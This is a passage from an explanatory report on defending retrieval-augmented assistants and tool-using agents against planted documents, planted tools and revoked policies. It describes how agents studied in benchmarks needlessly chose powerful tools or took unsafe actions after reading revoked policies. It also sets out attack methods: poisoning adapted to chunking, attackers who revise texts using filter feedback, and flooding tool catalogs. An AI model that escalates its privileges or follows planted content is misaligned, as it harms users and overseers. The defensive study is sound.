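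That is a much larger drop than in the shopping experiment, and the type of reranker is one plausible reason, since a cross-encoder has no habit of taking orders. Splitting the documents also does damage, because the words that made a planted document match the question may end up in different chunks. Nie and colleagues measure this with

retention = max s(q, c) / s(q, D)

where D is the whole planted document and the maximum is over its chunks c. With chunks of 128 characters, the median retention for the earlier attacks was only 0.30 to 0.34, so even the best chunk had lost about two-thirds of the original similarity.

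The researchers then built an attack that took chunking and reranking into account. It succeeded 89% to 96% of the time in the full pipeline, about as often as the earlier attacks had in the simple one. A version that considered only the retriever succeeded 14% to 15% of the time. The attacker needed to place a few documents and have open models similar to the pipeline's, but did not need the pipeline's own models or its exact chunk size. The attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time with the least favorable chunking method and size that the researchers tried.

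Accidental filtering is probably also weaker against planted claims than against planted commands, because a false claim can stay on the subject. Such claims can also be more effective than commands on current models. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a fixed set of web pages and asked for recommendations such as hotels or restaurants. They edited one page, revising the edit up to 20 times, and got a chosen business into first place in 62 of 124 trials. Plain claims about rankings and ready-made lists generally worked better than commands. The edited page was always among the model's sources, so the result applies only to the generation condition.

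Even a low success rate per page may give little protection when pages are cheap to make. If each planted page has a chance p of success and the attacker plants n of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 15% and five pages, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56%. The formula assumes that the pages succeed or fail independently. Similar pages in the same collection would not be fully independent, but several attempts will usually have a better chance than one.

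The protection is still worth having, since builders already run these components for good search and it requires nothing extra. It stops many careless attacks, including standard commands that anyone can copy. It is also a reason to choose a reranker that only scores relevance over one that follows written instructions, at least where outsiders can add documents. But builders can't reliably estimate how much protection they will get, because the same kind of pipeline stopped most attacks that ignored it but few that were designed for it, and builders can't control which kind they will face.

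That uncertainty matters less for an assistant that searches only files written by trusted staff than for one that reads the public web. With the public web, it is safer to assume that a determined attacker's page will reach the generator unless a dedicated defense, such as a document filter or a check on who wrote the page, blocks it.

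## How reliable are filters that screen retrieved documents?

The housing association could put a filter between the retriever and the generator to look for planted pages. A guard model trained to find hidden instructions, like the one from the shopping experiment, would probably let through a page of false repair advice, because the page contains no instructions for the assistant. Researchers have therefore tried checking for odd wording, unstable similarity scores, groups of near-identical results, contradictions between documents, and the reputation of the source.

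A filter's miss rate is the share of planted documents it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of genuine documents it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a filter that flags every document misses no planted ones but also flags every genuine one.

### Signals within a single document

Some planted text reads oddly, especially if a program assembled it to score well in a search. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter called RAGuard partly on this idea. (A separate, two-layer system has the same name.) It uses GPT-2, a small and old language model, to measure how surprising a text's words are:

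f(R) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(rᵢ | r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

RAGuard screens documents partly by a form of perplexity, calculated from the probability GPT-2 gives each word after reading the ones before it. A high value means unusual wording. RAGuard retrieves 15 documents instead of five and splits each into two parts. It flags a document if either part has unusually high perplexity, if the two parts differ in perplexity by an unusual amount, or if the whole text is unusually similar to the question. The cut-offs come from a random sample of 1,000 documents in the collection, with 2.5% of the sample beyond each one.

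RAGuard missed 3.8% of the texts planted by the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean ones. GPT-3.5 then answered 99.9% of the targeted questions correctly, compared with none when there was no defense.

Perplexity alone is a much weaker signal, because language models now write fluent planted text. In the same test, a filter that scored each text as a whole missed 40.7% of the planted texts and flagged 69.7% of the clean ones. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also found considerable overlap between the perplexity of planted and clean texts.

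Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, look for instability instead. Their method repeats the similarity calculation 20 times for each document, each time leaving out random words or random parts of the retriever. On every run it records a gradient g, which shows how the score would respond to small changes in the retriever's parameters. It then computes

consistency = ‖average of g‖ / √(average of ‖g‖²)

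The result is 1 if every run gives the same gradient and close to 0 if the gradients cancel out. Text optimized to score well may rely on a few fragile features, so its gradients should vary more. The method ranks documents with unstable gradients lower without changing their text.

As scored by a judge model, attacks succeeded 76% to 91% of the time on average without a defense, depending on the set of questions, and none succeeded with ProGRank. All three attacks used program-optimized text, so the results may not carry over to false claims in ordinary prose. Each search also covered only 50 clean passages plus the planted ones. The pipeline with ProGRank took 4.7 seconds per question. On clean HotpotQA questions, a score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.440 to 0.304, although results on Natural Questions improved slightly.

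### Agreement and contradiction

An attacker who plants several documents for one question often writes very similar texts. TrustRAG's first stage sorts the retrieved documents into two groups by their vectors and removes a group if its documents are too similar. Zhou and colleagues tested this stage on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success fell from 93% to 2% when two of the five results were planted, but only from 73% to 50% when one was, because a single planted document has no near-copies among the results. A second stage, in which the language model compares the documents with its own knowledge, reduced that 50% to 9%. This stage roughly doubled the running time, and it would probably help less with private files the model has never seen.

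Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, give each group of similar documents a suspicion score:

S = cos(q, μ) × log(m + 1) / σ

Here q is the question's vector, μ is the group's average vector, m is the number of documents in the group and σ is their average distance from μ. The filter removes the highest-scoring group of at least three documents. With five planted documents per question, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate against GPT-4o from 23–40% to 0–8%. Across three kinds of attack, the success rate against GPT-5 with the filter was 0–13%.

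Genuine documents also repeat one another. When paraphrases of correct passages were added to a clean collection, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the genuine documents, and accuracy fell to 72%, from 90% on the original collection. A landlord's guides could trigger the same filtering if they all restate the same manufacturer's manual.

A contradiction filter does the reverse and keeps documents that agree. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a language model first answers the question from each document separately. Another model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the filter keeps the largest set of documents whose answers are compatible. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. The filter would therefore remove two planted pages that contradict three genuine lock manuals, but it would remove the manuals instead if the planted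 pages outnumbered them.

The researchers prove that the chance of keeping a planted document shrinks rapidly as the number of results grows, provided that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the results and the contradiction checks seldom fail. The model they chose for those checks was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70.2% accurate on a deliberately difficult one.

Jiao and colleagues tested ReliabilityRAG beyond the one-fifth limit. With three planted documents among ten candidates, it cut attack success against GPT-4o on HotpotQA from 32% to 16%. With five, attack success was 46%, compared with 30% for an unprotected pipeline. Clustering filters and contradiction filters fail in opposite situations. Agreement alone is not enough to determine whether five matching pages come from five honest authors or one attacker.

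### The reputation of the source

Information about where a document came from could help to separate those cases. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity score by a weight for its type of source:

score(q, d) = cos(q, d) × λ(s)

The weight λ is 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.70 for organizations' reports, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The researchers chose these values by judgment. They tested the method on ten health questions and 120 documents. Ten of the documents contained planted false or misleading medical claims.

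The share of relevant documents in the first five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the share of planted ones fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 results across the ten questions. Four questions had fewer planted documents than before, four had the same number and two had more. A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, so precision could improve without improving protection against planted documents.

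The method can only promote good documents that the search has already found. If a false lock page has a similarity of 0.80 and is weighted as a user's post, it scores 0.32. An organization's guide needs a similarity of about 0.46 to outrank it, and if the search finds only two such guides, the false page may still reach the top five. The method also relies on accurate labels, so an attacker who could get a page labeled as government advice would benefit from the weighting.

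### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Most filters give each document a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. AUROC evaluates the scores independently of any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen planted document scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting as half.

A filter can rank documents perfectly and still catch nothing. Suppose it scores three genuine pages at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and three planted ones at 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. Every planted page scores above every genuine one, so the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.50 misses all three planted pages. A threshold of 0.25 would catch them without a false positive, but the builder would need to know to choose it.

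A filter's operating point is the threshold at which it runs, together with the miss rate and false-positive rate at that threshold. Small changes to the operating point can matter. *FilterRAG*, described in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), compares the words of a document with those of the question and answer. In a test with GPT-4, lowering its similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 reduced attack success and improved accuracy. At thresholds below 0.6, accuracy started to fall.

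### Test documents that were too easy to spot

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, October 2026) showed that many published results may reflect the test documents more than the filters. The planted texts in PoisonedRAG, the most widely used attack in this research, repeat the target question word for word, so a filter could do well just by detecting the question.

To test this, the researchers ran the filters twice on PoisonedRAG's own texts for Natural Questions, once with the repeated question and once without it, changing nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened texts for their target questions, so the second test was still relevant. For comparison, they included a simple rule that looked for little besides the question.

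| Filter | Missed, question included | False positives | Missed, question removed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity of the whole text | 100.0% | 0.5% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93.5% | 45.8% | 86.6% | 38.8% |
| Simple rule | 0.0% | 2.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% |

On the original texts, the simple rule caught every planted text and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the genuine ones. Among the published filters in the table, only TrustRAG's first stage also caught every planted text, but it wrongly flagged 14.9% of the genuine ones. Without the repeated question, the simple rule missed most of the planted texts, and so did RAGuard, whose AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. Even when the researchers adjusted RAGuard's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate, it missed 79.6% of the planted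 texts.

TrustRAG did much better because it looks for similar documents. Zhou and colleagues also found in their own tests of both stages together that attack success stayed low with or without the question. But PoisonedRAG plants five similar texts for each question, which other attacks need not do. This also partly explains ReliabilityRAG's poor result, since about half the candidates were planted, far more than its guarantee allows.

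A filter that catches most planted texts can still leave the user without an answer. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five results for each of 100 questions. For 86 of the questions, all five results were planted. The filter removed 99.0% of the planted texts, but for 84 questions it passed nothing to the generator. Passing nothing is safer than passing on false answers, provided the generator can handle an empty list.

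In a collection of medical papers, the planted texts were also so much shorter than the real ones that a rule based only on word count caught them all with no false positives. A filter the researchers had trained did equally well on these texts. In a control test where planted and genuine texts had similar lengths, the filter's AUROC was 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the planted texts at its normal threshold. At a threshold that gave 5% false positives, it would have missed 32.1%.

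By coincidence, RAGuard had the same AUROC of 0.953 on the original PoisonedRAG texts, where it missed 19.1%. The AUROC alone does not distinguish these two results. The trained filter's problem was mostly its threshold, which an owner can adjust if they accept some false positives. After the question was removed, RAGuard's scores no longer separated the documents well.

Kumar and Sahaym then examined 21 published evaluations of defenses. At least eight used planted texts that contained the target question, and another five used texts with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated passages. Two used texts with neither, and six could not be classified from the published material. Twelve gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defense used, and only one reported a ranking measure such as AUROC. RAGuard's original evaluation did report false positives.

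The exact percentages in this study are less certain than the flaw it identifies. Each collection had only 40 test questions and at most about 34,000 documents, and the pipeline used one small embedder and no reranker. The researchers also rebuilt most of the filters themselves, including RAGuard. Their version of RAGuard missed 19.1% of the texts even with the question included, while Cheng and colleagues reported 3.8%, so the two tests clearly differed. But the success of the simple rule doesn't depend on how well they rebuilt RAGuard, and it shows that a high score on the original texts is poor evidence that a filter can recognize false content.

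### False alarms when planted documents are rare

In many of these tests, about half the documents a filter examined were planted. In ordinary use, nearly all documents are genuine, so even a low false-positive rate can produce many more false alarms than real detections.

Imagine that the housing association's assistant answers 1,000 questions and the filter checks ten documents for each, or 10,000 in all. One of them is planted. If the filter detects 90% of planted documents and has a false-positive rate of 5%, the expected numbers are

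true alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false alarms: 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500

In ordinary use, fewer than one flag in 500 would be correct. In a test where half the documents were planted, about 95% of the same filter's flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct in ordinary use, the filter's false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. The lowest rate in the table above is 0.5%, and the filter that achieved it caught none of the planted texts.

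Whether 500 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged pages. If the filter drops them, losing one of ten pages about stiff locks will rarely hurt, because the others probably contain the same advice, but losing the only page about an unusual boiler could leave a tenant without an answer. If staff review them instead, they must read about 500 genuine pages to find at most one planted page.

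The choice can be put as a rule about costs. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard result from decision theory, which says to block a document when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

Here p is the probability that the document is planted, and ρ is the harm from letting a planted document through divided by the harm from blocking a genuine one. In the example, p for a flagged document is only about 0.0018, so blocking it makes sense only if a miss would do more than 550 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could be true for advice about gas leaks but is unlikely for advice about paint. The rule works only if p is a realistic probability, and many filters' scores are not realistic probabilities.

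A builder can't simply copy the false-positive rate from a paper either. In tests by Kumar and Sahaym, TrustRAG's first stage wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean documents in the medical collection and 66.5% in a financial one. Cheng and colleagues measured a rate of 20.5% for TrustRAG on Natural Questions without an attack and 55.2% during a PoisonedRAG attack. A builder can easily measure the rate without an attack in their own pipeline by running the filter on ordinary questions over trusted documents and counting the flags.

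The miss rate is harder to estimate because it depends on what future attackers do. Jiao and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew how GuardRAG worked and could use its responses to revise the planted texts. The attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 6% in their standard test and 77% without a filter. In a similar test of the filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained, 97.7% of the planted documents got through. Both attackers relied on feedback from the filter. A hosted service can limit how often anyone gets this feedback but may not be able to hide it completely, because its answers can reveal which documents reached the generator.

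## Should a tool router limit which tools an agent sees?

Unlike a document filter, which limits what a generator reads, a tool router limits what an agent can do. If the housing association's assistant has a tool that deletes tenants' records, a misunderstanding or a planted instruction can lead it to delete them. The router can prevent this by leaving the tool off the agent's list, provided the software rejects calls to unlisted tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) therefore treats the visible tools as the agent's standing authority, and argues that an agent should get high-risk tools only when the task and the user's authorization call for them. This applies the old security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the authority its task needs.

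Risk looks easier to take into account for tools than for documents. A collection may hold millions of documents, but a tool catalog rarely holds more than a few thousand tools, so someone can rate each one's risk in advance. A tool that deletes files is dangerous whoever uses it, while the danger of a page about locks depends largely on the reader. Limiting tools by risk is still difficult because some tasks need a dangerous one.

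### Ranking tools by relevance and risk

*Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* rated 6,108 tools from two public test sets, UltraTool and Seal-Tools. Three AI systems assigned each tool a level from 1 to 5 based on its name and description. The researchers settled cases where the ratings differed by two or more levels.

| Level | What a tool at this level can do | Share of UltraTool |
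|---|---|---|
| 1, safe | Read data that isn't sensitive, with no side effects | 47.1% |
| 2, low | Make minor, reversible changes or read non-sensitive personal data | 39.3% |
| 3, medium | Read sensitive data or make lasting changes | 7.6% |
| 4, high | Take irreversible actions or change security controls | 5.7% |
| 5, critical | Cause large-scale harm or severe loss of privacy | 0.2% |

The reranker gets its relevance and risk scores from two small networks added to an unchanged embedder. The risk network looks only at the tool, not at the request. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and for a request q and a tool t the reranker combines them as

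s(q, t) = relevance(q, t) − λ × risk(t)

The builder chooses λ, which sets how heavily risk counts. Suppose a staff member asks the assistant to correct one tenant's phone number. The assistant could use either a contact form or a database editor that can rewrite any record.

| Tool | Relevance | Risk | Score with λ = 0.05 | Score with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact form | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
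| Database editor | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The order changes at λ = (0.85 − 0.80) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.1. For a task that only the database editor could do, with a relevance of 0.90 against 0.30 for the form, the editor would still rank first at λ = 0.2. A modest penalty therefore mostly affects the order of tools that suit the request about equally well.

The researchers tested the reranker on 1,000 UltraTool requests with λ at 0.1, adding one part at a time. In the table, a risky tool is one rated 3 or higher. The last column covers only tasks that call for a risky tool and shows how often the first five results included a suitable one.

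| Router | Risky share of first five | Ranking quality (nDCG@5) | Needed risky tool retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original retriever | 0.176 | 0.429 | Not reported |
| Trained for relevance | 0.188 | 0.558 | 0.660 |
| With risk score | 0.138 | 0.551 | 0.506 |
| With scores shared among related tools | 0.145 | 0.562 | 0.489 |
| With fixed rule | 0.073 | 0.522 | 0.397 |

Training for relevance alone made the lists more useful but slightly riskier. The risk score reversed the increase in risk while barely reducing ranking quality. The fixed rule normally allows only one risky tool among the five, limits tools with several powerful permissions, and removes near-duplicates. It roughly halved the share of risky tools again. But when a task needed a risky tool, the chance of retrieving a suitable one fell to 0.397, from 0.660 with relevance training alone, so the agent would lack one in about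 26 more of every 100 such tasks.

The benefit also falls mostly on tasks that need a risky tool. When a task needed no risky tool, only 2.6% of the tools that the relevance-trained router returned were risky, and the fixed rule cut this to 1.0%. When a task did need one, 47.2% were risky. Together with the overall average, these figures imply that about nine in ten of the risky tools returned were for tasks that needed at least one. The lists for those tasks had more than two risky tools on average, so a router could remove some, but if it removed one that the task needed, the agent could not finish.

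The fixed rule was also almost certain to do well in this test, because it uses the same ratings that the test uses to count risky tools. Adding it directly to the original retriever reduced the risky share to 0.066. A builder with a rated catalog can therefore limit exposure to risky tools without training a risk score, although the trained version ranked relevant tools much better.

The ratings are uncertain too. A researcher who independently rated 150 of the tools chose the same level for only 60% of them and came within one level for 77.3%. The larger disagreements mainly involved tools with vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the human rated as riskier. For a landlord with tenants' bank details on file, those ratings matter most. A builder with 40 tools could reasonably rate them by hand. The study also measured only which tools appeared on the lists,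 not how much harm an agent would have done with them.

### Labeling powerful tools instead of hiding them

A builder could leave powerful tools on the list and tell the agent how powerful they are. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* The 544 test scenarios came from ToolPrivBench, which *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three powerful ones, and any of the six can finish the task. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error and the second works, so the agent never needs a powerful tool.

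The researchers labeled each description with a privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried instructing the models to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The table shows how often two of the models used a powerful tool at any point, and how often they finished the task without one.

| Help given | Qwen3.5-397B: used powerful tool | Finished without one | GPT-5.2: used powerful tool | Finished without one |
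|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Labels | 73.0% | 21.5% | 9.7% | 52.4% |
| Instruction | 53.5% | 39.5% | 4.8% | 68.9% |
| Both | 39.3% | 51.1% | 2.4% | 65.8% |

Labels look better on the benchmark's own measure, which counts only the cases where an agent picks a powerful tool before it has tried all the ordinary ones. On Qwen3.5-397B, labels cut that rate from 38.4% to 19.1%. But in most of the models that improved, the agent still used a powerful tool after trying the other ordinary ones. In one scenario, Qwen had to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, it switched to a powerful tool after one error, and with labels alone it switched after three. With both, it retried the first tool, which worked.

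The content of the labels mattered. When the researchers added response times in the same format, no model became significantly more careful, and some became less careful. Caution also reduces the number of tasks a model finishes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of scenarios without any help, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the errors.

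Labels and an instruction take very little effort to add, so they are worth including, but they can't guarantee anything because the agent can ignore them. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using them alongside enforcement. They also warn that the labels must come from a source an attacker can't change, which is hard to arrange when strangers write the tool descriptions.

### When outsiders can add tools

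Some agents search open catalogs where anyone can publish a tool. A risk score based on the description is weak protection there, because a malicious tool can have a harmless description. For *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) built malicious versions of eight real tools without changing what the descriptions promised. A reranker that read only those descriptions would have given both versions of each tool the same risk score. When the researchers also recorded what the tools did in trial runs, their rules classified 88% of the 16 tools correctly. Analyzing the source code revealed more dangerous behavior but led the rules to block more harmless tools. The sample is tiny, but the results support testing tools before they enter the catalog.

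An attacker can also push legitimate tools off the list. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) assumes an attacker who can publish many tools and has a sample of likely requests, but cannot see the router or the existing catalog. In a catalog of 11,759 tools, the attacker needed to plant an average of 145, or about 1.2%, to target one kind of task. Planted tools then filled all five places on the list for 91% of new requests of that kind, and agents built on three OpenAI models chose a planted tool 94.6% to 96.1% of the time. Targeting every kind of task in the catalog would probably require far more planted tools, because the attack targets one kind at a time.

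Jawad and Brunel argue that safeguards on the agent's choice can't fix this, because they depend on a legitimate tool still being on the list. A later check might stop a planted tool from sending money, but it can't restore the booking tool that the router never returned, so the tenant's lock stays broken. The researchers therefore compared how defenses in the router itself performed against 100 planted tools.

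| Defense | All five places planted | Agent chose planted tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Guard model that looks for injected instructions | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Keyword search combined with embeddings | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Reranking for variety | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Ranking partly by reputation | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 0.0% | 41.4% |

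The guard model had no effect because the planted descriptions contained no instructions. The limit per publisher worked best, but the attacker in this test used a single account, and a few more accounts would get around it. The limit therefore needs a catalog where new accounts are hard to create. Jawad and Brunel left vetted company catalogs out of their study, since an attacker would first have to compromise a trusted publisher.

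Even when the router keeps the legitimate tool on the list, the model still has to choose it. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) had a retriever pass ten tools to a small open model, which picked one. In each of ten rounds, an attacker replaced five planted tools after seeing the model's last choice. A trial counted as a success only if the model chose a suitable tool in every round. From 1,000 trials, they calculated an upper bound, the highest success rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence. With that many trials, the bound is only two or three percentage points above the observed rate.

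When the attacker crowded the list with near-duplicates, a retriever that removed near-duplicates and normalized lookalike characters raised the bound from 0.20 to 0.45. The same defense raised it only from 0.20 to 0.22 against plausible distractors, which were tools that looked suitable but did nothing useful. Even when the researchers forced a suitable tool onto the list, the bound was 0.43. The models often favored tools with words such as "official" in their names. One model chose an empty tool called "TimeBridge Pro [official]" over a working booking tool in nine rounds out of ten.

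Choosing correctly in all ten rounds is a severe test. After one round, the bounds were 0.55 for crowding and 0.50 for distractors. With no planted tools, the four models that Yeon and colleagues tested chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time. Those models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, and planted tools may mislead larger models less often. The results still suggest that a better router can reduce crowding more easily than it can prevent a model from choosing badly among the tools the router returns.

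### Choosing tools before the agent reads anything

In a vetted catalog, planted instructions are a bigger worry than planted tools. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark of 97 tasks and 629 attacks, introduced a simple defense in which the language model picks the tools that the user's task requires before the agent reads any outside content, and the software removes the rest. An agent asked to summarize emails, for example, keeps the tool for reading them but not the one for sending them. The filter cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 7.5%.

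The filter worked well because many of the users' tasks only required reading, while the attacks required writing or sending. In 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so the filter could not help. It also fails when the agent can't know at the start which tools it will need.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's tasks are of that kind. They wrote 60 tasks in which the agent learns what to do next along the way. For instance, it might have to log in before paying and fetch a code from its email. The table shows the same filter's results on those 60 tasks.

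| Model | Tasks finished, no filter | Tasks finished, filter | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 8.3% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 1.7% | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The filter removed tools that looked unnecessary at the start but turned out to be essential. Attacks failed largely because the agents could do very little. The agents also had instructions not to ask the user for confirmation. A real assistant could ask for a missing tool, though each question takes some of the user's time, and a planted instruction could also cause the assistant to ask.

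Defenses that adjust permissions during the task did better, but they still blocked a lot of useful work. With DRIFT, which makes a plan and checks departures from it, the same three models finished 30% to 37% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded at most about 3% of the time. With Progent, which updates a set of permissions as the agent works, they finished 7% to 25%. *AutoDojo* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both finished 18.3% of the tasks with DRIFT and less than 7% with Progent. A one-time filter suits an assistant with short, predictable jobs much better than one that has to work out the steps of a purchase as it goes.

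### Checking the call as well as the list

A short list of tools doesn't limit what the agent does with them. An agent asked to record a payment of 23.50 could choose the right tool and still record 2,350. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends separate limits on which tools the agent can see, when it may call them, which arguments it may pass and how much data they return.

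Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, describe a system that turns the user's message into a temporary permit. The permit states what kind of action the user wants, on which records and within what limits, and text from documents and web pages can't widen it. The system uses the permit to cut the tool list by about 80%, then checks every proposed call against it.

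In tests with 54 synthetic attack tasks and three open models, the shorter tool list alone only reduced the share of tasks in which a model proposed something unsafe from 50–93% to 44–70%. Adding the check on calls stopped all the unsafe proposals. In a toy version of the system, the check prevented every unsafe action even when the agent could see all the tools, so it seems to matter more than the shorter list.

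The complete system was safe but not very useful. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, it carried out no unsafe actions, although it accepted 40 unsafe drafts for a person to review. In 108 harmless trials, it completed no task directly and produced 36 drafts. Most of the other harmless trials failed because the model wrote a malformed call, which better models might avoid. For the permits, the models identified the general kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the exact records to cover only 18% to 58% of the time. Where possible, a builder should take these limits from structured data, such as the record open on the user's screen.

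Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, tried to reduce how much legitimate work gets blocked. A language model writes a plan from the user's request, and ordinary code then checks tool calls against that plan in a few millionths of a second. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools into 44 that only look up the user's own data, 24 that write or act on the outside world, and one that fetches web pages. The 44 lookup tools skip the check because a lookup triggered by an attacker does no harm until the agent changes or sends something.

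Shavit replayed old GPT-4o runs on 76 of the tasks. Exempting the lookups removed many false alarms without changing attack success at the harmful step. With limits on tools and arguments, the system would have missed 4.3% of attacks, but it flagged a legitimate call in 27.6% of harmless tasks. A second model that reviewed the flagged calls reduced this to 21.1% without releasing any harmful ones. AgentDojo's simple filter scored 6.5% on the same tasks with no loss of useful work, so the more complex system added little on this benchmark. In a small live trial with a current agent, none of the attacks worked even without a defense, so the benefit for current models is unproven, at least against this well-known attack.

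These results favor a router that leaves ordinary lookups available but restricts tools that pay, delete, send or change something. The tool for fetching web pages should be restricted too, even though it only reads, because the address it requests can carry private data out. Lookups also need a limit on whose data they can return. A plan made from a tenant's question about locks can show that the agent needs to search repair files, but not whose files that tenant may see.

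## Which rules must be enforced before the language model reads anything?

A search system usually stores a document's permissions as metadata, which is data about the document kept alongside its text. Metadata may also be the only record of whether the document is still valid and where it came from. The search software can use these fields, but the generator normally receives only the text.

Permissions must be enforced before the prompt is assembled. If a builder only copied the metadata into the prompt, the prompt would contain the neighbor's entry code along with a request not to reveal it. *Authorizing access to data with RAG implementations*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises builders to assume that a language model may repeat anything in its prompt to the user. AWS also warns against relying on guardrails or a model's built-in safety to protect data, because neither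 takes the user's identity into account. In the design AWS recommends, the application decides what the user may see and sends those limits to the database separately from the user's message.

It is less clear whether rules about validity and origin must be enforced before the model reads anything. A withdrawn policy is rarely secret, so the prompt could include a label such as "withdrawn in March". It could also include the name of the source, which source-aware reranking already uses. However, a model might ignore these labels, as some agents ignored the privilege labels on their tools, and many systems leave them out altogether.

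### A revoked policy that ranked first

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) measured what happens without the label. Agents that work over long periods often have a memory, a database of facts and instructions from earlier sessions that they search like any other collection. When a new fact contradicts an old one, many memory systems mark the old one invalid but keep it so that people can later check which rule applied on a given date. The paper tested whether searches take this mark into account.

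The tests covered five systems: Graphiti, Zep (which uses the same engine), mem0, langmem and cognee. Each of nine scenarios paired a revoked policy that allowed something harmful with a current one that forbade it. For example, one revoked policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000, and another let staff send personal data to outside vendors. In one scenario the revoked text was a direct instruction to grant access. An agent searched the stored memory with an ordinary question, read the results and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Nine models from six suppliers, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, ran each scenario ten times.

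When the researchers wrote the records in directly, Graphiti and mem0 returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Graphiti did so with its default settings, and mem0 did so only after the researchers switched off its built-in filter for expired records. Langmem and cognee had deleted the old record, and Zep offered no way to enter a policy as already revoked. Shen and colleagues suggest that the old policies ranked higher because they used more absolute wording, which similarity search tends to favor.

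The table shows how often agents then took the unsafe action, over 1,620 trials for each defense.

| Defense | What it does | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passes on whatever the memory returns | 43.1% |
| Prompt warning | Tells the agent to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Output filter | Blocks a chosen action that conflicts with current policy | 18.1% |
| Retrieval filter | Removes records marked revoked before the agent reads them | 0.0% |

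The warning achieved little because nothing in the prompt showed which policy had been superseded. With Gemma-3-27B, the unsafe rate even rose, from 38.9% to 43.3%. The output filter did better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which they acknowledge no real system would have. Its effect also varied widely between models, cutting Kimi-K2.6's unsafe rate from 41.1% to 5.6% but Gemma's only to 34.4%.

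More capable models were not reliably safer. With no defense, GPT-5.5 took the unsafe action in 33.3% of trials and Grok-4 in 52.2%. Grok-4-Fast, a cheaper model, had the lowest rate, at 15.0%. A model may treat the stricter policy as the current one, but it cannot verify which policy is current.

Agents with the retrieval filter took no unsafe actions, which is less surprising than it looks because the filter removed the text that permitted the unsafe action. Agents whose memory never returned a revoked policy also took none in 2,430 trials. The more useful finding is that the later defenses compensated poorly when the filter was absent.

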